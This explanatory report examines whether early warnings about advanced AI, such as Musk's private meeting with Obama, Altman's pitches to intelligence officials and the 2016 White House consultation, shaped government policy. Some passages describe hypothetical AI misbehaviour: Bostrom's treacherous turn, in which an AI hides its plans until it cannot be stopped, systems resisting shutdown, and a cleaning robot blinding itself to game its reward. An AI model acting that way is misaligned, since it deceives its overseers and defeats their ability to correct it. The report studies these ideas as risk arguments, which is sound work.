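# Early private warnings about AI risk and their effect on government policy

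## What the early warnings said and how their effect can be measured

Between about 2014 and 2019, a small number of company founders, scientists and philosophers warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. They did so in books, newspapers and open letters, and some also warned presidents, ministers and their staff in private. Several governments have since created bodies to test AI models and passed laws on the most capable ones. It is hard to establish how much of this resulted from the private conversations, from public campaigning or from unrelated causes, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an effect.

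### The claim and the people who made it

The warnings concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody had built either, and the AI of the time was much narrower. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about the danger in an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. Their examples of recent progress were self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and voice assistants on phones.

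*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of faster progress in AI to 2012, when better hardware let researchers build much larger neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. These networks learned to recognise images and to play most Atari video games as well as people do, and later beat a world champion at the board game Go and the champion team at the computer game Dota 2. Nearly all of these systems could do only one thing. The main exception was the language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text and turned out to be usable for many tasks. A person warning a minister in 2015 therefore had to rely on argument, because there was very little they could demonstrate.

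The core of the argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what goals such a machine might pursue. He described an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can please the sponsor only in ordinary ways, such as giving useful answers and making money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more reliably. If people could still stop it, it has reason to hide the plan until they no longer can. Bostrom called this the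 treacherous turn. Laboratory tests could therefore miss the danger, because a safe system and a dangerous one hiding its plans would both behave well.

The example illustrates a more general claim, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence: a system with almost any goal will do better at it if it stays switched on and gathers resources. The system could therefore be dangerous even if nobody made it hostile. Together with the intelligence explosion, this made the danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

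Other researchers have disputed several of the steps. Paul Christiano argued that a sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely because slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. Ben Garfinkel doubted that we can infer how the AI systems people choose to build will behave from how most possible systems would behave. He noted that most arrangements of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave some window open, yet engineers still build aeroplanes with every window shut. Burden and colleagues judge that the case remains plausible despite these objections and never strictly needed a sudden leap. The speed still matters a good deal to governments, because gradual progress would produce visible failures that officials could react to, whereas a leap would leave them with only the advance warning to act on.

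On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). By October he was saying publicly that governments needed to begin regulating AI (The Christian Science Monitor, *Will the machines take over?*).

The best-known joint statement of the period, an open letter on AI research, began at a private conference of AI leaders, described in *The future of artificial intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, organised the conference. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, it took place in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 with Musk present, and he announced $10 million for research on 15 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*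 (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), dates the letter to 11 January and counts over 70 first signatories. Thousands more people signed later. The signatories included Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading researchers who have since disagreed sharply about the danger.

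The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had to be mild for all of these people to sign it. The letter refers to "potential pitfalls" and recommends more research, but it contains no request for regulation and no mention of extinction or superintelligence. Its strongest statement is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

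The sharper warnings were in an attachment by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. They explained that a system choosing the best actions for a task would rationally avoid being shut down, and they compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even when a fire is unlikely. But an official would have reached the point about shutdown only on the seventh page, after labour markets, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The attachment also quoted a panel that the main American association of AI researchers had convened in 2008–09. The panel's members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, and anyone who wanted to play the warning down could have cited them.

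### Private warnings, public campaigns and access

In this report, a private warning is one that someone gives to a head of government or an official in a meeting, memo or closed briefing, without addressing the public. A public campaign is an organised effort to change policy by publishing open letters, protesting, using the media or mobilising voters. Access is the ability to get time with a decision-maker or the staff who draft decisions.

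Many warnings were partly private and partly public. The 2015 letter was public, but it came out of an invitation-only meeting. Musk was on camera when he told a gathering of American state governors in July 2017 that AI needed regulation. Written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry is meant for officials but is usually published. In these cases, a later change in policy is not clear evidence for the effect of either private or public warnings, since the official may have responded to the argument or to the headlines about it.

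Access to officials does not by itself mean that a warning affected policy. An hour with a president may change nothing, and a junior official who drafts one paragraph of a strategy may matter more than the president.

### How a problem reaches the policy agenda

The policy agenda is the set of problems getting officials' serious attention at a given time. The most widely used account of how problems reach the agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984 after studying US health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces Kingdon's account to the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move through an organisation separately and meet more or less by chance.

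*Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes the three streams that Kingdon distinguished. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one issue to another, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, proposals develop slowly as specialists criticise and amend one another's ideas until they no longer seem strange, a process Kingdon called softening. The politics stream covers what motivates those in power: their beliefs, the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government. Policy changes markedly only when all three streams meet during a short policy window. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to join the streams by keeping a favoured proposal ready and attaching it to whatever problem is in the news. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they cannot open the window themselves.

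On this account, an early warning can fail for years and still matter. A conversation in 2015 might have changed no decision at the time but made the subject respectable among advisers, or produced a proposal that somebody picked up when a policy window opened. A rival theory gives early warnings less importance. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy often stays the same for long periods and then shifts abruptly when an issue moves to people with no commitment to the old approach. Such a shift needs little preparation, so on this theory a government could have acted quickly on AI even without a decade of private conversations.

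Kingdon's model is perhaps too easy to apply. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies that a specialist had picked as good examples of its use and found that few engaged seriously with theory. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report the complaint that researchers use the model's terms without agreeing on what they mean. Almost any policy change looks in hindsight as if somebody used a policy window to bring it about. The model helps describe what a warning might have contributed to a policy change, but it cannot show whether the warning actually contributed.

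### What makes officials heed a warning

The closest thing to a systematic study of warnings is *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), which compared how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about conflict in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Christoph Meyer explained that he began by doubting the usual account, in which leaders ignore many good warnings. He suspected that the literature might exaggerate the quality of the warnings and underestimate how hard it is for a decision-maker to know whom to believe.

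*When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019) found that earlier research had over-counted warnings. Most of the documents that scholars later treated as warnings were not clearly labelled as warnings, or were so heavily hedged that a busy reader could miss the message. The 2015 letter on AI fits that description rather well.

They singled out six factors that decide whether a warning persuades:

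- how hard the particular case is to diagnose
- how much the government has politically at stake
- the ability and credibility of the insiders who warn, such as diplomats and intelligence analysts
- how far a small group of highly credible outsiders engages with the issue
- how many other matters compete for attention
- the leanings that policy-makers already have

For AI, these factors point in different directions. The outsiders were famous and some had built the technology, which helped. But diagnosis was very hard, because nobody had seen a superintelligence, whereas officials who worry about a civil war can study earlier ones. And in 2015 few governments employed insiders who could have judged the argument and repeated it in their own name. The comparison is limited because conflict warnings concern events weeks or months away, while the AI warnings concerned events decades away.

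Meyer and colleagues also found that warnings from inside government are influenced by warnings from outside and by the climate that media and campaign groups create. This matters when comparing private access with public campaigning, because an adviser who briefs a minister on AI may be passing on what the adviser read in a newspaper.

### A scale of effects

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, a chapter by Meyer and his co-authors, separates three kinds of claim in a warning: what will happen, why it matters to the listener, and what to do. It concludes that warnings need a finer test than whether successful prevention followed. The scale below applies that advice to government action on AI, with illustrative examples.

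| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No trace | A minister hears a warning over dinner and no surviving record mentions it |
| 1 | A recorded reply | An official writes back that the department will keep the subject under review |
| 2 | Wording in an official document | A government report gives a paragraph to superintelligence |
| 3 | Money, staff or a new body | A government pays for a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities |
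| 4 | A binding rule | A law makes developers report safety tests on models above a compute threshold |

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a model falls under a rule. The levels are ranked but don't measure distance, so the step from 2 to 3 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2. Only government action counts, so Musk's $10 million for research is excluded. Level 0 means that no trace of an effect survives, but there may still have been one. Meyer and colleagues count greater attention and a change of attitude as kinds of success, and a minister can become more attentive or change attitude without leaving a written record.

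Whether a warning succeeded also depends on what the warner wanted. The 2015 signatories asked for research, so public research funding would have fully met their request at level 3. Someone who asked for regulation and got the same funding would have largely failed.

### Tying an effect to a cause

A high score on the scale does not show that the warning contributed to the outcome. The usual method for testing this in a single case is process tracing, in which the investigator works out which dated steps must have occurred if the causal claim is true, and then looks for them. For example, if a founder says a talk with a minister produced a paragraph in a government report, the talk must have come before the drafting. A later date would refute the claim, but an earlier one proves little. Political scientists call this a hoop test because the claim must pass through it to remain possible.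 A note from the minister telling the drafters to add the founder's point would be a smoking gun, which strongly supports the claim but whose absence does not refute it. Weaker clues, such as a phrase of the founder's that reappears in the minister's speeches, are called straws in the wind. Very rarely, a piece of evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the rest.

The investigator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the warning. Claims that a warning influenced policy often look weaker after this comparison. For example, the remarks on long-term risk in the White House's 2016 report on AI might have appeared without Musk's meeting with Barack Obama, because Bostrom's book and the open letter were already in print.

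Most accounts of private warnings about AI come from the people who gave them. They may remember the conversation as more decisive than it was, and they stand to gain a reputation for foresight. Officials at the meetings have their own reasons to stay silent or to claim they had already thought of the risk. A warner's account therefore establishes at most that the meeting took place and what the warner meant to say, unless a calendar entry, minutes or another witness supports the rest.

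Failed warnings are even harder to find. A private warning that fails may leave only a diary entry, without the petitions, press cuttings and perhaps lost vote that a failed public campaign leaves. Nobody knows how many people warned a minister about AI in 2016 without effect, so nobody can work out a success rate, and the known cases probably make private warnings look more effective than they are. The known cases can also understate the effect, since an official who was persuaded in private may never say so.

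The effect of a private warning is also hard to separate from other influences. By the time a government acts, its officials may have heard a warning, read the newspapers, hired an adviser who shares the warners' views, watched a rival country move and seen a startling new product. Several of these may have contributed, and one may have led to another. The private conversation may have made an official take later headlines seriously, or the headlines may have secured the conversation. Process tracing can sometimes show that a warning supplied a particular sentence, person or proposal, but it can seldom show how much the warning contributed to the decision.

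## Private meetings with presidents and officials, 2015 to 2019

### Musk and Obama in 2015

The best-known private warning about AI is the one Elon Musk says he gave President Barack Obama in 2015. The fullest account is in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023). In 2012 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Musk that AI belonged on his list of threats to civilisation, alongside world war and asteroids. Musk raised this with his friend Larry Page, who ran Google, and Page dismissed it. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise enough money to stop the deal and failed. He began hosting dinners on how to counter Google and make AI safer, and he asked to see Obama. They met alone in May 2015, and Musk described the danger and proposed that the government regulate AI. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson,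 though he also realised that the president would not act.

Press reports from 2015 describe a different occasion, a dinner in San Francisco on 13 February. Obama spoke at a cybersecurity summit at Stanford University that day and later dined at a restaurant as the surprise guest of Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, according to Haute Living's *President Obama, Marc Benioff and Elon Musk Dine At Spruce* (2015). Musk was there, but Business Insider's *Here's where President Obama dined with Elon Musk and Marc Benioff* put the party at about a dozen big names from the industry. In April 2023 Musk posted that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*, mentioned the February dinner directly after the post, so a reader could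 easily take the two for one event. They were probably separate, since a dinner for a dozen is hardly a one-on-one meeting. The president's schedule for that day in HistoryCentral's *February 13, 2015 Day 25 of the Seventh Year* lists the summit, a roundtable with business leaders and a party fundraiser but omits the dinner, so a meeting's absence from an official schedule is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

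Musk was telling the story in public by September 2018, when he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he had met Obama "just for one reason" and that Obama "certainly listened" (quoted in Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors*). In the same interview he called his years of effort futile and complained that nobody had listened, as TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) reported. He repeated the story in his *Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015. In April 2026 he told a jury under oath that he had "spent an hour" warning Obama when almost nobody was using AI, according to Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI*.

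These versions agree that a private meeting about AI took place in 2015 and that no action followed. The 2018 version is probably the strongest evidence, because Musk gave it more than five years before he sued OpenAI. But all of them come from Musk. He was Isaacson's source, and the complaint quotes Isaacson's sentence about the dinners word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm Isaacson's account. Only Isaacson dates the meeting to May. Musk's dates for this period also vary. Isaacson writes that Page called Musk a "specist", someone biased towards his own species, at a birthday party in 2013, but Kastle FM reported that Musk testified it happened in 2015.

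OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, raised this weakness by asking whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He also asked for press reports or White House statements, according to trial notes published by AIChief. A lawyer's questions are not evidence, and the trial did not settle the point because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). None of Musk's accounts cites a visitor log, a calendar entry or an aide who remembers the conversation. Obama's White House published most of its visitor logs, so a matching entry may exist, but it would show only that the two men met.

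### Obama's public answer

Obama came closest to a reply 17 months later, when he guest-edited the November 2016 issue of the magazine Wired and chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI, according to MIT News. In extracts printed in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he said that his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry about hostile states and other groups breaking into computer systems, which he considered much like its existing cybersecurity work. He favoured a "relatively light touch" on regulation and heavy public investment in research. He said the United States was probably spending less than $1 billion a year on AI, while a programme on the scale of the space race would cost about $80 billion. He himself worried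 mostly about wages, jobs and inequality.

Obama therefore knew the argument and had decided that it was not urgent. The word "yet" leaves room for a later change of mind, but it is weak evidence of Musk's influence at best. Obama could have learned the argument from Bostrom's book or the open letter, which had both been public for well over a year.

In the interview, Obama did recall another private conversation, an earlier lunch at which Ito had described a self-driving car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. Somebody has to decide which it should do. Obama called the point "very elegant" and credited Ito. Ito had given him a small, concrete problem about cars that officials would soon have to regulate. As far as his own accounts show, Musk warned of a very large danger and asked for regulation in general terms, without a bill, a proposed agency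 or a draft order that Obama could have handed to his staff. In Kingdon's terms, he had a problem but no worked-out proposal. Musk's meeting scores 0 on the scale of effects.

### The letter that Musk and Altman held back

Musk was also preparing a public appeal that spring with Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator. Altman had written in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in early March he argued for government regulation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the surviving emails between the two men. Together with the complaint and Isaacson's account, they give the following sequence for 2015.

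| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Altman asks Musk about drafting an open letter on AI to the US government, and they begin to look for signatories | Musk's complaint |
| April | Hassabis tells Musk he has heard of a letter to the president calling for regulation | Musk's complaint |
| May | Musk warns Obama in private | Isaacson |
| 25 May | Altman suggests that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
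| 24 June | Altman sends a plan for the lab and proposes to delay the letter, and Musk agrees | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| 11 December | The founders announce OpenAI | Musk's complaint |

Musk wrote to Hassabis in defence of the letter, using an argument that a company could accept. He said good regulation might speed AI up in the long run, because without it an AI could cause some great harm and the public would then demand a ban on the research. Five days after raising the matter, Hassabis announced the first meeting of an AI ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk joined the board, hosted the meeting at SpaceX and concluded that the board was a façade meant to slow regulation down. If he was right about the motive, the rumour of a public letter had prompted the company to act within a week, though the timing alone cannot show that. Isaacson places the board's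 only meeting before Musk's approach to Obama, which leaves a few weeks at most for the board to meet, for Musk to become disappointed with it and for him to get a meeting with the president.

In the June email, Altman thought it best to get the lab going before releasing the "regulation letter". He would release it with a message that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory and expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk's whole reply was "Agree on all". The email later became an exhibit at the trial and appears in TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*.

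According to the complaint, the letter was published on 28 October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Musk, Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. This is very likely a confusion with another open letter. The lab was not yet public in October, so the moment Altman was waiting for had not arrived, and the plan was to leave Musk's name off. The public demand for regulation had reached the stage of drafts and prospective signatories, but it seems to have given way to founding the lab. Musk's other appeals to government achieved nothing, and this one might have achieved nothing too.

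### OpenAI as the result of a failed warning

According to Isaacson, Obama would not act, so Musk "then turned to Sam Altman". Over a small dinner in Palo Alto, the two decided to found a non-profit research laboratory that would publish its software openly and keep Google from controlling the field alone. If this account is right, the meeting with Obama had its greatest effect outside government.

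The emails support a weaker version. Musk and Altman had been working on the letter since March, so Musk did not first turn to Altman after the meeting. Altman proposed the lab, and Musk at first replied only that it was "probably worth a conversation". Altman's stated reason, which had nothing to do with Obama, was that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The meeting with Obama could have prompted Musk's decision only if it came first, but its date is known only as "May", so it cannot be placed before the email of 25 May. Musk usually gives a different explanation, as Axios noted, saying that OpenAI would not exist if Page had not called him a speciesist.

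Obama's inaction probably removed one alternative to founding OpenAI. If Musk had believed that Washington was about to regulate AI, he would have had less reason to fund a rival to Google. He spent more than $44 million on OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, according to the complaint. But he already feared Google before the meeting, and would have continued to even if it had gone better. Without the meeting, OpenAI would probably still have been founded.

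Within weeks of the lab's launch, people disagreed about whether it reduced the danger. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist Gregory describes the larger pattern, in which the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI.

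### Musk and the state governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk took his warning to state governments, telling the summer meeting of the National Governors Association that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and that regulation had to come early, because by the time governments reacted it would be too late. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported his argument that a regulator had to make every team pause at once, because a company that slowed down alone would hear from its shareholders that competitors were moving faster. As an example of the danger, Musk described an AI that starts a war with fake news, forged emails and false press releases to raise the value of defence shares. AI took up only a small part of an hour that also covered driverless cars and space travel.

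Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had made a point of cutting regulation, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they would be dealing with, and asked him at the session what a state should actually do. Musk said that government should first learn about the technology, a much smaller request than his opening call for rules. Three weeks later, Korosec (2017) published an article titled *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado later told the broadcaster NPR how silent the room had become. He and his colleagues were evidently impressed, but no state law on advanced AI followed from the session.

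That amounts to level 1, and the warning was public, since Musk gave it on camera. He did have private information, though. According to Gregory, Sutskever had emailed Musk less than a week earlier that the world was not prepared for coming changes in capability, and that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Musk told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI. He was also funding one of the teams that he wanted a regulator to slow down, which could be evidence either for or against his sincerity.

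### Altman's meetings with intelligence officials

In 2017, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, after interviewing more than a hundred people close to Altman, and Landymore summarizes their account in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. When asked for his source, Altman replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that Altman had invented it and that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*.

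Unlike Musk's case, this story comes from people who received the warning, not from the man who gave it. They are anonymous and were speaking nearly a decade later, when Altman had many enemies. The lack of evidence also doesn't prove that no secret programme existed. China did publish a national AI plan in July 2017, with the aim of leading the world by 2030, and a second-hand account of it could have sounded like a Manhattan Project. But a published industrial plan is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argued that Chinese strategy still put long-term development first. On the available evidence, the official's judgement looks sound.

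Musk had told Obama that AI itself was dangerous and asked for rules. Altman instead warned that a rival might get there first, and asked the government to pay his company to go faster. Unlike Musk, he made a specific proposal with a price. The officials took it seriously enough to check the facts, which is level 1, but there is no published account of the government paying the billions he wanted.

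That year, OpenAI executives discussed an idea that staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, who advised the company on ethics, had suggested an international body through which countries could cooperate on AI safety and avoid an arms race. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, instead considered playing world powers against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war that included China and Russia. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund the company, because not funding it would be "kind of dangerous". Each government would pay for fear that the others already had. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to resign.

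OpenAI disputes what this amounted to. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that the company called the plan one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Marantz added that OpenAI also defended itself by saying it had talked of giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. A statement in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* says the discussions were about frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations. The same article notes that The New Yorker had seen documents from the time and found that executives liked the plan. Nobody is known to have presented it to a government. Still, the plan suggests that some people at OpenAI thought they could use the fear of AGI to get money from governments, which makes the official's reading of Altman's pitch easier to believe.

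### Why officials discount a warning with a price attached

An official who cannot check a warning has to consider how likely the speaker would be to give it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official puts the chance of a secret Chinese project at 10%. A disinterested expert would report such a project 80% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it did not. After hearing the expert, the official should raise the estimate to 64%. If the speaker instead stood to receive billions of dollars, and would report the project 90% of the time if it existed and 60% of the time if it did not, the official should raise the estimate only to about 14%. This speaker may be honest, but the official learns little from the warning because the speaker would probably give it whether or not the project existed.

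A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest should count for more. Musk makes this argument when he stresses that he did not use his hour with Obama to promote Tesla or SpaceX. The argument has some force, but government money was not his only possible interest. He had recently tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, and regulation would have affected Google first. Axios reported that Savitt suggested at the trial that Musk's fears grew whenever somebody else was in charge. Even a request to be regulated can benefit the person making it. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman's message was roughly that his product was so frightening that somebody had to regulate him. Marantz said this turned out to be a very good sales pitch, especially to the researchers Altman wanted to hire, many of whom were frightened themselves.

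Critics extend this suspicion to the whole subject. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and chose to answer the evidence against smoking with calls for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, so that present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. By that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about extinction and praising their voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone agreed on this in a secret meeting and thinks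 it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

Kayser-Bril's theory fits 2023 better than 2015. It explains well why companies repeated the warning once they had products to protect, but it cannot explain where the warning came from. At the time Musk says he met Obama, OpenAI did not exist, and no government was close to passing an AI law that a company might want to distract it from. Kayser-Bril also writes that US government documents from 2016 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the White House report of that year did discuss long-term risk.

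The main reply is that people with nothing to sell gave the warning first. I. J. Good published the argument about an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Hawking, Russell and Bostrom held university posts when they took it up. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Defenders of the warnings would add that a motive does not make a claim false. Critics can answer that academics also gain from alarm, through grants and book sales, and the open letter of 2015 did ask for research money. Still, a professor's grant is tiny beside the billions that Altman wanted, and Hinton gave up a salary. An official in 2017 would have done well to weigh Russell's warning separately from Altman's, but a busy one may not have, since the two men used much the same vocabulary. In that case, an exaggerated claim about China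 could have made officials slower to believe the next person who came to talk about AGI, even one with no company to fund.

### Xi Jinping's study session and Boris Johnson's speech

Two national leaders spoke about the dangers of AI in these years, though no private warning is known to have prompted them. On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership group of about 25 people, devoted one of its regular study sessions to AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping described AI as a strategic technology that would drive a new industrial revolution. He also asked officials to study and guard against its risks and to keep it safe, reliable and controllable.

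Xi's remarks reach level 2, but it remains unproven that a private warning contributed to them. Gao, a scientist, briefed the whole leadership in a closed session, and Xi then called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The national AI plan of July 2017 already contained the same demand, so Xi could have made it without hearing anything from Gao. In Chinese policy, "controllable" often means that the country does not depend on foreign suppliers, which has little to do with a machine escaping human control. Gao's lecture is not public, and nothing in the official summary shows that he raised superintelligence.

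Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, devoted much of his speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019 to technology. He wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots to care for the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". The image comes from a well-known 1984 film, so Johnson needed no briefing to use it. His chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had written about the risks of advanced AI on his public blog and could have suggested the subject, but no minute, draft or memoir connects his views with that sentence. In the speech, Johnson proposed a technology summit in London the following year. He wanted new technologies to reflect open societies and warned at greater length about surveillance by authoritarian states and by household gadgets. The speech contained the words, which makes it level 2 at most, but the British government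 did not treat the danger they described as a problem that needed a policy.

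## How official inquiries answered the warnings, 2015 to 2018

Public inquiries usually publish some reply to the evidence they collect, so they leave a fuller record than a private meeting with a president. Between 2015 and 2018, the warnings about advanced AI came up at a United Nations event, in a White House consultation and before two committees of the British Parliament. The White House gave the most considered answer and argued that the warnings should change policy very little.

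### The White House consultation of 2016

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, ran the consultation. On 3 May 2016 it announced public workshops on AI and a new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates research policy across government. The subcommittee's members were officials from 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency. The process ended with two Council documents, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and a companion research plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016).

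| Date in 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | The White House charters the subcommittee |
| 24 May | Workshop on law and governance, Seattle |
| 7 June | Workshop on AI for social good, Washington |
| 15 June | The subcommittee orders a research plan |
| 23 June | Workshop on emerging topics, Palo Alto |
| 27 June | OSTP asks the public for written comments |
| 28 June | Workshop on safety and control, Pittsburgh |
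| 7 July | Workshop on social and economic effects, New York |
| 22 July | Comments close, with 161 responses |
| 6 September | OSTP publishes the responses |
| 12 October | The Council issues its report, along with the research plan |

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person. Conn (2016) described the first two for the Future of Life Institute in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*. Computer scientist Oren Etzioni opened the series by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with artificial general intelligence later, and that current effort should go to issues such as jobs and privacy. Many speakers after him in Seattle also put short-term concerns first.

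A one-day meeting in Pittsburgh was devoted to loss of control. MIRI (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the mathematics of safe AI, reported that it attended. Several speakers referred to a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke. The paper discussed a cleaning robot rather than a superintelligence. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision, and one that learns by experiment might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Like the self-driving car that Joi Ito described to Obama, the robot was a small example that an official could picture. The officials later quoted the paper's whole list of problems in their report.

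OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics for written comment, the third of which was "the safety and control issues for AI". Respondents had less than four weeks to reply and were limited to 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016), the two OSTP officials who led the work, made all 161 responses public in September.

### What the worried respondents asked for

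Most of them asked for research. MIRI proposed three kinds: how to specify goals that match what people want, how to make a system pursue its goals reliably, and how to make it tolerate mistakes in its design, for example by giving it no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown. MIRI also warned that developers who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety, and recommended incentives for companies and countries to cooperate. But it advised against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain about the future and AI could do so much good in the meantime.

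The other submissions collected in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* were similar. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford offered four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to stop a system from resisting interruption and how a system could infer what its users want. The Future of Life Institute wanted more money for a long list of research areas. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding so that researchers could address the problem before serious failures occurred. A Boeing employee was the most alarmed, writing that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", but asked only for long-term engagement with the ethics.

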